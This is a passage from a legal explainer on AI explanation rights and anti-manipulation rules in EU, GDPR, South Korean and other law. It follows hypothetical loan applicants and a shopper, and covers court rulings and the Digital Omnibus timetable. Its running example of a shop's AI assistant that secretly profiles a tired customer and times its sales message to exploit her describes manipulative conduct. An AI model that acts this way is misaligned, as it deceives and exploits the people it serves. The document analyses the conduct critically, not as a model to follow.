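The group had also wanted organisations to make available their design choices and their reasons for using a system. Annex IV makes part of this a duty. The provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, must document the system's general logic, what it is "designed to optimise for" and any trade-offs. The provider keeps this file for the authorities, so the applicant never sees it. The provider also does not have to show that a simpler model would have performed worse.

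### Article 13 informs the bank, not the applicant

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers such as the bank can interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Although the article has "transparency" in its title, it does not create a right to an explanation.

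Suppose a software company sells the bank its credit model. Loan officers might learn from the instructions how often borrowers with a given score fall behind on payments, but the applicant has no right to the instructions. Under Article 26(11), the bank must tell him that it used a high-risk system in a decision about him, but not why the system gave him 54 points. ALTAI, the group's self-assessment list, has the same gap.

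Article 13 still matters to him indirectly, because a bank that doesn't understand the software it bought cannot explain a refusal to anyone.

### What the GDPR promises

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. As under the earlier British rules, an organisation may automate such a decision on the basis of a contract, a law or explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

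Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right to ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for that person. The organisation normally has a month to answer and may not charge for it. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

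### Did the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Scholars began to argue about these clauses two years before they took effect. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it contained no such right.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi pointed out that the General Data Protection Regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71. The safeguards listed in Article 22 are human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision. An earlier draft from the European Parliament had included an explanation in the article itself, so its omission looked deliberate.

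They also argued that Article 15 does not contain the right. The GDPR requires the same "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation first collects someone's data. At that point there is no decision to explain, so the phrase could only refer to how the system works in general. If the phrase meant the same in Article 15, the bank could tell the applicant only that "Our system considers income, debt and time in the current job".

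Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. The bank's general sentence would not help the applicant do that. They also doubted that explaining a system could be separated from explaining its decisions. Their point holds for the points formula, because an applicant who knows the formula and his own data can work out his 54 points. It is weaker for a neural network, because a layperson could have a correct general description and still have no idea how it applied to him.

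Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that even if a right to an explanation existed, it would leave each person to discover and challenge a bad system alone. They expected more from duties to assess and certify systems in advance.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first had to settle what counts as an automated decision. A German lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a score on her. She asked SCHUFA which data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to lenders.

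If SCHUFA was right, people in her position could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency had taken no decision, and the lender that had did not know how the agency calculated the score. An employee at the lender might also have signed the refusal, in which case the decision was not "solely" automated.

On 7 December 2023 the court ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies where another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

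The ruling makes it harder to avoid the GDPR by having a person sign off on an automated result. If an outside firm ranks job applicants and the employer's recruiter rejects everyone below fiftieth place, the ranking itself could count as the decision, and a rejected applicant could ask the firm about it. But the court did not say how strongly the recruiter has to rely on the ranking, so it is unclear whether the ranking would still count as the decision if the recruiter overruled it in a third of cases. The case also concerned a score from a separate company, and it is less clear how the ruling applies when a bank calculates a score itself and an officer considers it along with other evidence.

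### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU ruled on what an explanation has to contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested she could not afford it.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything it had not already told CK. It had told her that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. In October 2019 the court found this insufficient. Someone who knows that two factors count equally still does not know whether either of them raised or lowered the score.

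That decision was final, but the agency supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, concluded that the agency had done enough. CK sued again. A Viennese court then appointed an expert to determine what the agency owed her. He listed:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
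- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. She had reason to check, because the information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, although the phone operator had turned her down for poor credit. The Viennese court asked the CJEU how much of the expert's list the GDPR required.

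### Why an algorithm is not an explanation

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one relevant, and the Polish one important. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then turned to Article 12, which requires information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Finally, they looked at the purpose of the right and reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it, so the right to contest would lose much of its value without an explanation.

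The judges concluded from this that a person can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. Sending a complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the organisation used and how, even if the system is complex.

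The last point goes well beyond the expert group's guidelines, which accepted records and audits as substitutes when nobody could explain a black box. Under the judgment, a bank that uses a black box for automated refusals must still give the applicant an explanation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar position in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, but in the EU the position comes from the highest court.

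The bank's points formula is short enough that a sentence or two of commentary might make it intelligible, but a list of a neural network's parameters would not be intelligible to the person who received it.

The judges also suggested that, for a credit profile, the Viennese court might find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A bank can verify this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, even for a neural network, by running the altered application through the model and reading the new score. A bank cannot verify a feature attribution as directly.

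The court did not say which change the bank should mention when several might each have got the applicant the loan. If the bank mentioned only his income, he would not learn that it had counted another man's debts, unless it also listed the data it used. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed counterfactuals for this purpose in 2018, partly because they do not require anyone to explain how the system works internally. The judges may have known the proposal, but they did not cite it, so the similarity is not evidence that it influenced them.

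### Can anyone check that the explanation is true?

The word "actually" in the court's formula rules out invented reasons, and it is the closest that EU law has come to NIST's principle of explanation accuracy. It was needed because the agency had shown CK a favourable result that differed from the profile sent to the phone operator. The CJEU held that CK could demand to see the profile that was sent. The agency would also have to explain how the two came to differ.

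The Viennese court had also asked whether the information must be detailed enough for CK to verify it herself, which was the purpose of the expert's list of other people's scores. The CJEU did not grant her that. She can check that the data about her are correct through the general right to a copy of her data. But if the explanation involves other people's data or trade secrets, the agency must give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much she may see.

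Austrian law had generally ruled out access that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a country may not decide the outcome of the weighing in advance. A company therefore cannot refuse access merely by claiming a trade secret. In the loan case, the bank could show its full formula to the authority, whose staff are bound to secrecy. The authority might then order the bank to tell the applicant that his debts lowered his score by 18 points, but let it withhold the starting score.

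This protects both sides reasonably well as long as the authority has the skilled staff and time to test a model, but the applicant has to trust that it does.

### What the judgment settled

In the court's words, Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation". This right covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person, so a bank cannot answer the applicant with a general description of its system. The court took this reading from its adviser's argument in *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024). Selbst and Powles were therefore right on the main question.

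Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right on a narrower point. The judges used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, and did not find the right in Article 22 or treat the recital as binding. People therefore have to ask for the explanation. The right also covers only decisions that count as automated under Article 22, so it does not apply when a loan officer actually weighs an automated score against other evidence.

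The worry that Edwards and Veale raised still applies, because few people would pursue a dispute over €10 a month for as long as CK did. CK won a final decision in October 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU was still answering questions about how to enforce it.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

Lenders face a broader duty under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225* (2023). It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing does not produce the decision alone. A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an officer review every file.

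The directive gives the consumer a right to human intervention. Guillem Izquierdo's *Los derechos del consumidor* divides this right into three safeguards: a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to express one's point of view, and a review of both the assessment and its outcome. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Because the explanation concerns the consumer's own assessment, the dispute over whether explanations should be general or individual hardly arises.

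The three safeguards work together. The applicant learns from the explanation that his recorded debts lowered his score, he replies that most of them belong to another man, and an employee then reviews the file and can approve the loan. The directive does not define the "risks" that the bank must mention. They might include mistaken records, or poor accuracy for people with short credit histories.

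The directive also limits what information lenders may use. According to the European Parliament's summary, social networks do not count as an external source of information for the assessment. A bank's explanation for refusing someone credit should therefore never be based on their friends' posts.

The directive does not cover mortgages or loans above €100,000, so a home buyer has to rely on the other laws. Even where it applies, the lender reviews its own decision, and the consumer gains no right to the loan.

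A directive also works only through national law, unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, which apply directly. Member states had to apply their new rules from 20 November 2026. Austria did so with a new consumer credit act, according to the press release *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (APA-OTS, 2026). Spain was late, and *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (Qué!, 2026) reported on 2 October that the Commission had given the country two months to adapt its law. If a government has not put the directive into national law, a consumer generally cannot enforce it against a private bank.

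### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person then has a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

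Because of the words "they consider", an applicant who believes that the refusal was discriminatory does not have to prove it before the bank owes him an answer. The meaning of "on the basis of" is less certain. Recital 171, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so an employer could argue that its recruiter read the software's ranking but relied mostly on the interviews.

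The explanation a person receives may contain little detail. A bank might write, "Our system gave you 54 points, and we refuse applications below 60. The main elements were your debts and your short time in your job." This covers the system's role and the main elements, but not the weights or a counterfactual. However, the recital says the explanation should provide a basis for people to exercise their rights, and a court could use this to demand more, much as the CJEU did with the GDPR.

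Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Credit directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with effects that the person considers harmful |
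| Who can ask | Anyone subject to such a decision | A consumer who applies for credit | Any affected person |
| Who must answer | Whoever makes the automated decision, including a scoring agency | The lender | The deployer |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, with its logic, risks and effects on the decision | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
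| Human review | Yes, if the decision rests on a contract or consent | Yes | No |

The credit directive is usually the loan applicant's best choice. Article 86 matters more to people the other two laws don't cover. Suppose a benefits officer stops a family's payments after reading a risk score along with the file. If the officer really weighed the evidence, the decision was not solely automated, so the GDPR right may not apply, and the credit directive doesn't apply because no credit is involved. Article 86 would still entitle the family to learn what part the score played.

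Article 86 does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people, because the AI Act does not count such software as AI. If the bank's employees had written the points formula themselves, Article 86 would not cover it, but the GDPR and the credit directive still would.

### The Digital Omnibus and its timetable

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package to simplify digital law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records that the European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the member governments on 29 June. The text took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

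The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the start of the duties for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Duties for systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The lawmakers explained that the technical standards for companies and the official guidance were late, and that many countries had not yet set up authorities to supervise the rules.

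The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, including Article 13 on instructions for deployers and the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system was involved. It does not cover Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's official online version, marks passages that the Omnibus changed and shows no change to this article. Formally, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the date that the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave before the Omnibus.

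It is doubtful whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article covers high-risk systems, but Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, has been postponed. A bank could argue that its credit model is not legally a high-risk system until December 2027, so Article 86 does not apply to it. The applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, and that the lawmakers' reasons for the delay do not fit his case because a bank needs no technical standard to write him a letter explaining its decision.

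The wording of the act's rule for older systems favours the bank over the applicant. Under the amended Article 111(2), as shown in Osborne Clarke's copy, the act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if the design later changes significantly. Operators include deployers, so read literally, the rule exempts every bank, employer and benefits office that uses a system available today, whichever side is right about Article 6(2). A court might read the rule more narrowly, because the lawmakers' explanation of it is mostly about giving providers more time.

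The exemption can also outlast December 2027. If a company sells a credit model before that date, it may keep selling it afterwards, and the lawmakers confirm that later copies are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Banks regularly retrain their models on new loans, but the amended article does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The delay has little effect on the loan applicant, because the Omnibus leaves his rights under the GDPR intact and the credit directive now applies as well. It matters more for the job seeker and the family, since Article 86 may be the only one of the three laws that covers a decision in which a person took a real part. The act sets a final deadline for systems intended for public authorities, so a benefits office has until 2 August 2030 to comply even if its system's design never changes.

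## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's laws on explanations do little for the shopper, because she decided to buy the sleep tracker herself. Article 5 of the AI Act is more relevant to her, since it bans AI systems that influence people in certain ways, even when those systems are not high-risk.

Two of the AI Act's bans concern manipulation. Point (a) of Article 5(1) covers manipulative techniques, and point (b) covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both have applied to providers and deployers since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

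According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive ones after amendments from the European Parliament. They also extended the ban to systems that distort people's behaviour without anyone intending it.

### Four conditions for a banned technique

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which appeared in February 2025 and do not bind courts, divide point (a) into four conditions. All of them have to hold:

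1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

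A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The European Commission counts briefly flashed images and messages masked by other sounds as subliminal techniques. It also includes misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. The shop did something similar when its assistant's message listed the tracker's good reviews and left out the reason for the timing. In 2019 the Council of Europe's ministers did not make clear whether "subliminal" includes hidden targeting. The Commission's list gives the shopper some support for arguing that it does.

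Purposefully manipulative techniques influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system may learn such techniques from its training data, or because people rated its responses more highly during training when it used them. A shop that gave its assistant only the goal of selling more therefore cannot escape the ban by showing that no employee chose to target tired customers. The shop would have a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions against harm.

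Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to get money. A chatbot that invents a fact by accident usually falls outside the ban, particularly if its provider warned users about such errors and built in safeguards.

For the third condition, the European Commission borrows from EU consumer law. An authority only has to show that the technique is likely to change the decision of an average member of the targeted group, not that a particular sale would have failed without it. If a message is tailored to one person, the authority may consider that person instead. The Commission adds that an informed decision requires people to know about "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". Few shoppers know about these effects, so a hidden technique can satisfy this part of the test fairly easily.

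The harm in the fourth condition can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, an authority considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it builds up, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Brief, reversible harm usually counts for less.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

Under point (b), an authority has to show that the system exploited a vulnerability rather than that it used a banned technique. It still has to show material distortion and significant harm. It does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because the groups that point (b) protects are already less able to make one.

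The European Commission gives the example of an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Another example is a system that exploits older people's cognitive decline to sell them unnecessary insurance. A social or economic situation can be temporary, and the Commission mentions unemployment and over-indebtedness. A lender could therefore break the ban if the loan applicant were deep in debt and its system sought out people like him and pushed ruinous loans on them.

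The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, and the shopper's tiredness after a bad day would presumably be excluded for the same reason. She might have a case under point (b) if her worries about her health amounted to a long-term mental impairment that the shop exploited. Otherwise she has to rely on point (a).

### Testing the shop's assistant

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by whether people know about the influence and can freely accept or reject it. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A language-learning app that uses a subliminal technique need not be manipulative if it offers the technique openly and users freely agree to it. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself.

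In one of the Commission's examples of manipulation, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions so that a company can offer them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The shopper's case is very close to this. The shop did not raise its price, but it also used a hidden profile to choose the moment.

The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. This distinction is less helpful here, because the shop profits from the sale but the tracker may also improve the shopper's sleep.

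| Part of the test | The shopper's case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an AI system | The shop's assistant builds her profile and writes to her | Met |
| Banned technique | It writes when she is tired, for reasons it does not disclose | Probably met |
| Material distortion | She may not have bought the tracker at noon | Met if the timing was likely to change her decision |
| Impaired informed decision | She doesn't know how the shop uses her profile | Probably met |
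| Significant harm | She paid €300 and has thirty days to return the tracker | Probably not met |

So the shop probably manipulated her without breaking Article 5. Manipulating more customers would not necessarily change this. The European Commission considers the scale of a harm, but also says the effects on each individual must be material and significant.

Repeated purchases could matter more. If the assistant sold her something for €300 twice a month, she would spend €7,200 in a year, almost a quarter of a €30,000 income. She could no longer return most of the purchases, and a court might well consider that loss significant.

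### Is the harm threshold too high?

The European Commission says the bans exist to protect individual autonomy, yet the main types of harm it lists do not include the loss of autonomy itself. A company may therefore interfere with someone's choices as long as the consequences stay small, which conflicts with the ban's stated purpose. A shopper manipulated into buying a tracker has a complaint about how the shop treated her even if the tracker works perfectly and she keeps it.

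The Commission defends the threshold by arguing that it should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the act's highest fines. Without a threshold, a regulator might have to decide whether an AI-written reminder about the last day of a sale is an illegal technique. The Commission also notes that EU consumer law covers manipulative business practices without requiring significant harm, so smaller cases can be dealt with under that law.

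That answer is reasonable for the shopper, but consumer law covers only businesses' dealings with consumers. Suppose a public benefits office uses a chatbot that plays on a claimant's anxiety to talk her out of an appeal. She is not a consumer, so she may have to rely on Article 5, which would require her to show that giving up the appeal harmed her significantly.

### Does gradual influence escape?

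In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected instead that harm can build up even when no single event is serious enough to cross a threshold. The draft they examined also covered only physical and psychological harm, a restriction lawmakers later dropped.

The European Commission partly answers them in its guidelines. It says that psychological harm may accumulate over time and not be apparent at first, and that authorities should consider cumulative effects. Authorities also do not have to wait for harm to appear if it is reasonably likely. One example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which may eventually contribute to suicidal behaviour.

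Proving the cause remains difficult. Suppose the shop sends its message to 1,000 customers at one in the morning and to 1,000 similar customers at noon. In the first group, 60 people buy the tracker, compared with 40 in the second. The late hour probably produced about 20 extra sales, but nobody can tell which of the 60 buyers would have refused at noon. An authority can use these figures to show that the technique is likely to affect an average customer. It would find it harder to connect a year of such messages to one person's debts or depression, and it would need records that the shop holds.

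Some gradual influence may never lead to an identifiable decision. For example, an assistant might slowly make a person more anxious about her health without causing any identifiable purchase. The Commission includes people's opinions and beliefs in its account of distorted behaviour, but the act's ban still applies only if the person takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.

### What Article 50 makes companies disclose

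Article 50 of the AI Act contains four disclosure duties. They broadly took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duties.

| Duty | Who has it | Effect in the shopper's case |
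|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Provider | She already knew |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can detect it | Provider | A mark would not reveal why she got the message |
| Tell people when a system for emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is used on them | Deployer | Probably none, because she typed her messages |
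| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | None |

The third duty does not apply here, even though the assistant detected when she had had a bad day. The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, and the words she types are not biometric data. If she had spoken to the assistant and it had detected sadness in her voice, the shop would have had to tell her that an emotion recognition system was operating, but not that sadness made her a better sales prospect.

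The Commission approved the content of these guidelines on 20 July 2026. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only once it has formally adopted them in every official language. The duties themselves do not depend on their adoption.

Under the guidelines, the first duty covers chatbots in online shops, even if the chatbot starts the conversation. It does not cover ordinary recommender systems, which choose what to show people without conversing with them. If the shop had displayed the tracker in a panel headed "You might like", Article 50(1) would not have required it to mention AI, even if it had used the same profile to choose the tracker and decide when to show it.

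The European Commission says that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking or buying, should disclose whom they act for as well as that they are artificial. Knowing whom an agent acts for is more useful against manipulation than knowing only that it is a machine. For example, a traveller who learns that a friendly booking agent works for one hotel chain can treat its advice with more caution.

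The Commission says in its press release, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), that the duties will reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. This is plausible when the influence depends on a false belief about who is speaking or whether an image is real. Someone who knows that a voice is synthetic is less likely to send money to a caller claiming to be their nephew. But the shopper held no such false belief. She did not know the shop's methods, which Article 50 does not require the shop to disclose.

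### Can an explanation make manipulation lawful?

The European Commission cites recital 137 of the AI Act, under which complying with Article 50, which requires notices about the use of AI, does not indicate that a system is lawful. In its guidelines on the Act's bans, the Commission also warns that deepfakes and chatbots may still distort people's behaviour despite such notices.

A fuller explanation could change the result, because the test in Article 5 depends partly on what people know. The shop might add one of two sentences to its message:

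- "We recommend this tracker because you often wake at night."
- "We are writing now because you tend to buy late at night after a bad day."

The first sentence is true but does not disclose the targeting, so it would not let her make an informed decision. It might even count against the shop. The Commission cites a 2013 EU court judgment, *Trento Sviluppo*, for the point that accurate information can mislead consumers if a business presents it in a way that distorts their decision.

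The second sentence reveals the influence while she can still resist it. If she buys the tracker anyway, an authority will find it harder to show that the shop impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The same sentence on page 40 of the terms and conditions would have little of this effect, because she would not be thinking of it at one in the morning.

Even a clear and timely explanation is not a complete defence. Recital 29 extends the ban to techniques that people recognise but cannot control or resist. A compulsive player might read a game's notice that its rewards are unpredictable because this keeps people playing, and still carry on until he has lost his savings. An explanation is an even weaker defence under point (b), because that ban does not depend on whether the person could make an informed decision. For example, a child who is told why a toy is prompting her to climb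 the shelves may still climb them.

The European Commission encourages companies to explain how their systems work and to give users control over them, as ways to keep persuasion lawful. An authority can therefore weigh an explanation as evidence, along with the system's effects on people.

### Consumer law and the Digital Services Act

The shopper's most promising route at present is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it does not require significant harm. She could argue that the shop misled her by not saying why it had contacted her. The shop would answer that every seller tries to choose a good moment and that an average consumer knows this.

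Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, also forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission regards such designs, known as dark patterns, as examples of the techniques in Article 5 of the AI Act if they are likely to cause significant harm.

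But Article 25 covers only platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces where other businesses sell, so it does not apply to a shop that sells only its own goods. It also excludes practices that the consumer directive or the GDPR already covers, so even a marketplace customer's complaint may fall under the consumer directive instead.

The act requires a form of explanation for recommender systems. Under Article 27, platforms must state in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations, why some criteria count for more than others, and any options for changing them. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. This option would help the shopper more than a description of her profile, if she found the setting.

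### Enforcement so far

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three breaches concerned the blue tick beside users' names. Anyone could buy it, but people might take it as proof that X had checked who owned the account. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the same law. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

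The X case was about a misleading symbol, so it provides little evidence of how authorities would treat an assistant whose statements are all true. The TikTok case is closer to the shopper's because it concerns a system that learns what keeps each person engaged.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans in the AI Act, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them. Governments were supposed to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025, but many were late, which was one reason for the Digital Omnibus. A complaint about manipulation is unlikely to succeed in a country where no authority is ready to receive it.

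### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the consumer directive with a directly applicable regulation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid all traders, not only platforms, to design or operate online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would not require significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread breaches.

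An annex would ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions false claims that a product is almost sold out. The assistant told the shopper nothing false, so its carefully timed message would have to fall under the general ban in Article 10. The shop could argue that choosing when to send a message is not part of designing or operating an interface.

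Article 12 might also help her, because it would ban targeted advertising based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health data. She would have to show that her profile contained such data and that the recommendation was an advertisement. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 does not include this ban.

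Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome two clarifications. One is that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision, so a company could break the law by manipulating people into staying online even if they buy nothing. The other is that someone can be vulnerable because of personal circumstances as well as age or disability. However, the circumstances must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, and a shop would argue that one bad day is not enough.

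The proposal is weaker on addictive features, which include certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects to this in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting companies' business models. Among public consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in system. She also fears that companies will cite the off switch to defend manipulation, and asks lawmakers to clarify that a feature can be unlawful even if users can turn it off.

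Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission during the consultation that existing law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but says such design has spread anyway because regulators must prove unfairness through a complex assessment in each case. The consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026).

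The European Parliament and the member governments still have to negotiate the text. Under the Commission's proposal, companies would have twelve months to comply after the law enters into force.

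## Explanation and manipulation rules in South Korea and China

South Korea modeled its AI law on the EU's AI Act but left out the bans on manipulative systems. China has no general AI law and instead regulates particular uses, including recommendation algorithms and AI companions. Both countries have also published ethics texts.

### South Korea's ethics standards of 2020

In December 2020 South Korea's science ministry published national AI ethics standards with three principles: human dignity, the public good, and technology that serves its proper purpose. Ten requirements follow from these principles, including transparency. Under the transparency requirement, organisations should make AI as transparent and explainable as the situation calls for, weighing this against the other principles, and should tell users in advance that a product uses AI and what risks it carries.

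The standards are soft law, and none of the ten requirements deals with manipulation. The closest requirement forbids using AI to harm people, but the shop could argue that it meant only to sell a sleep tracker, not to harm the shopper.

### Which systems count as high-impact

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which some translators call the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that operate in a listed area and may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The listed areas include hiring, loan assessments and decisions about public services, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET.

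The ministry's guidelines narrow the category considerably. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains that the guidelines cover hiring software only if it is fully automated, and only certain types of loan review that AI significantly affects. Most systems that leave a person in charge of the decision are not covered. The ministry said that few systems other than highly autonomous cars currently qualify, and that the rules are aimed at future risks.

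The software may thus fall outside the category if a recruiter reads its ranking before rejecting someone. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, people can ask for an explanation even if a human made the final decision.

Companies can ask the ministry whether their system is high-impact, but a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee criticised the act for leaving unclear who has which duties, according to the November news report *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026).

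### What operators must be able to explain

Under Article 34, operators of high-impact AI must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining three things: the system's final results, the main criteria behind them, and an overview of the data used to develop it. For the bank's credit model, an explanation might read:

- Result: "The applicant scored 54, and the cut-off is 60."
- Main criteria: "Income, debt and time in current job."
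- Training data: "Loans to 200,000 customers with domestic credit records, and whether they repaid."

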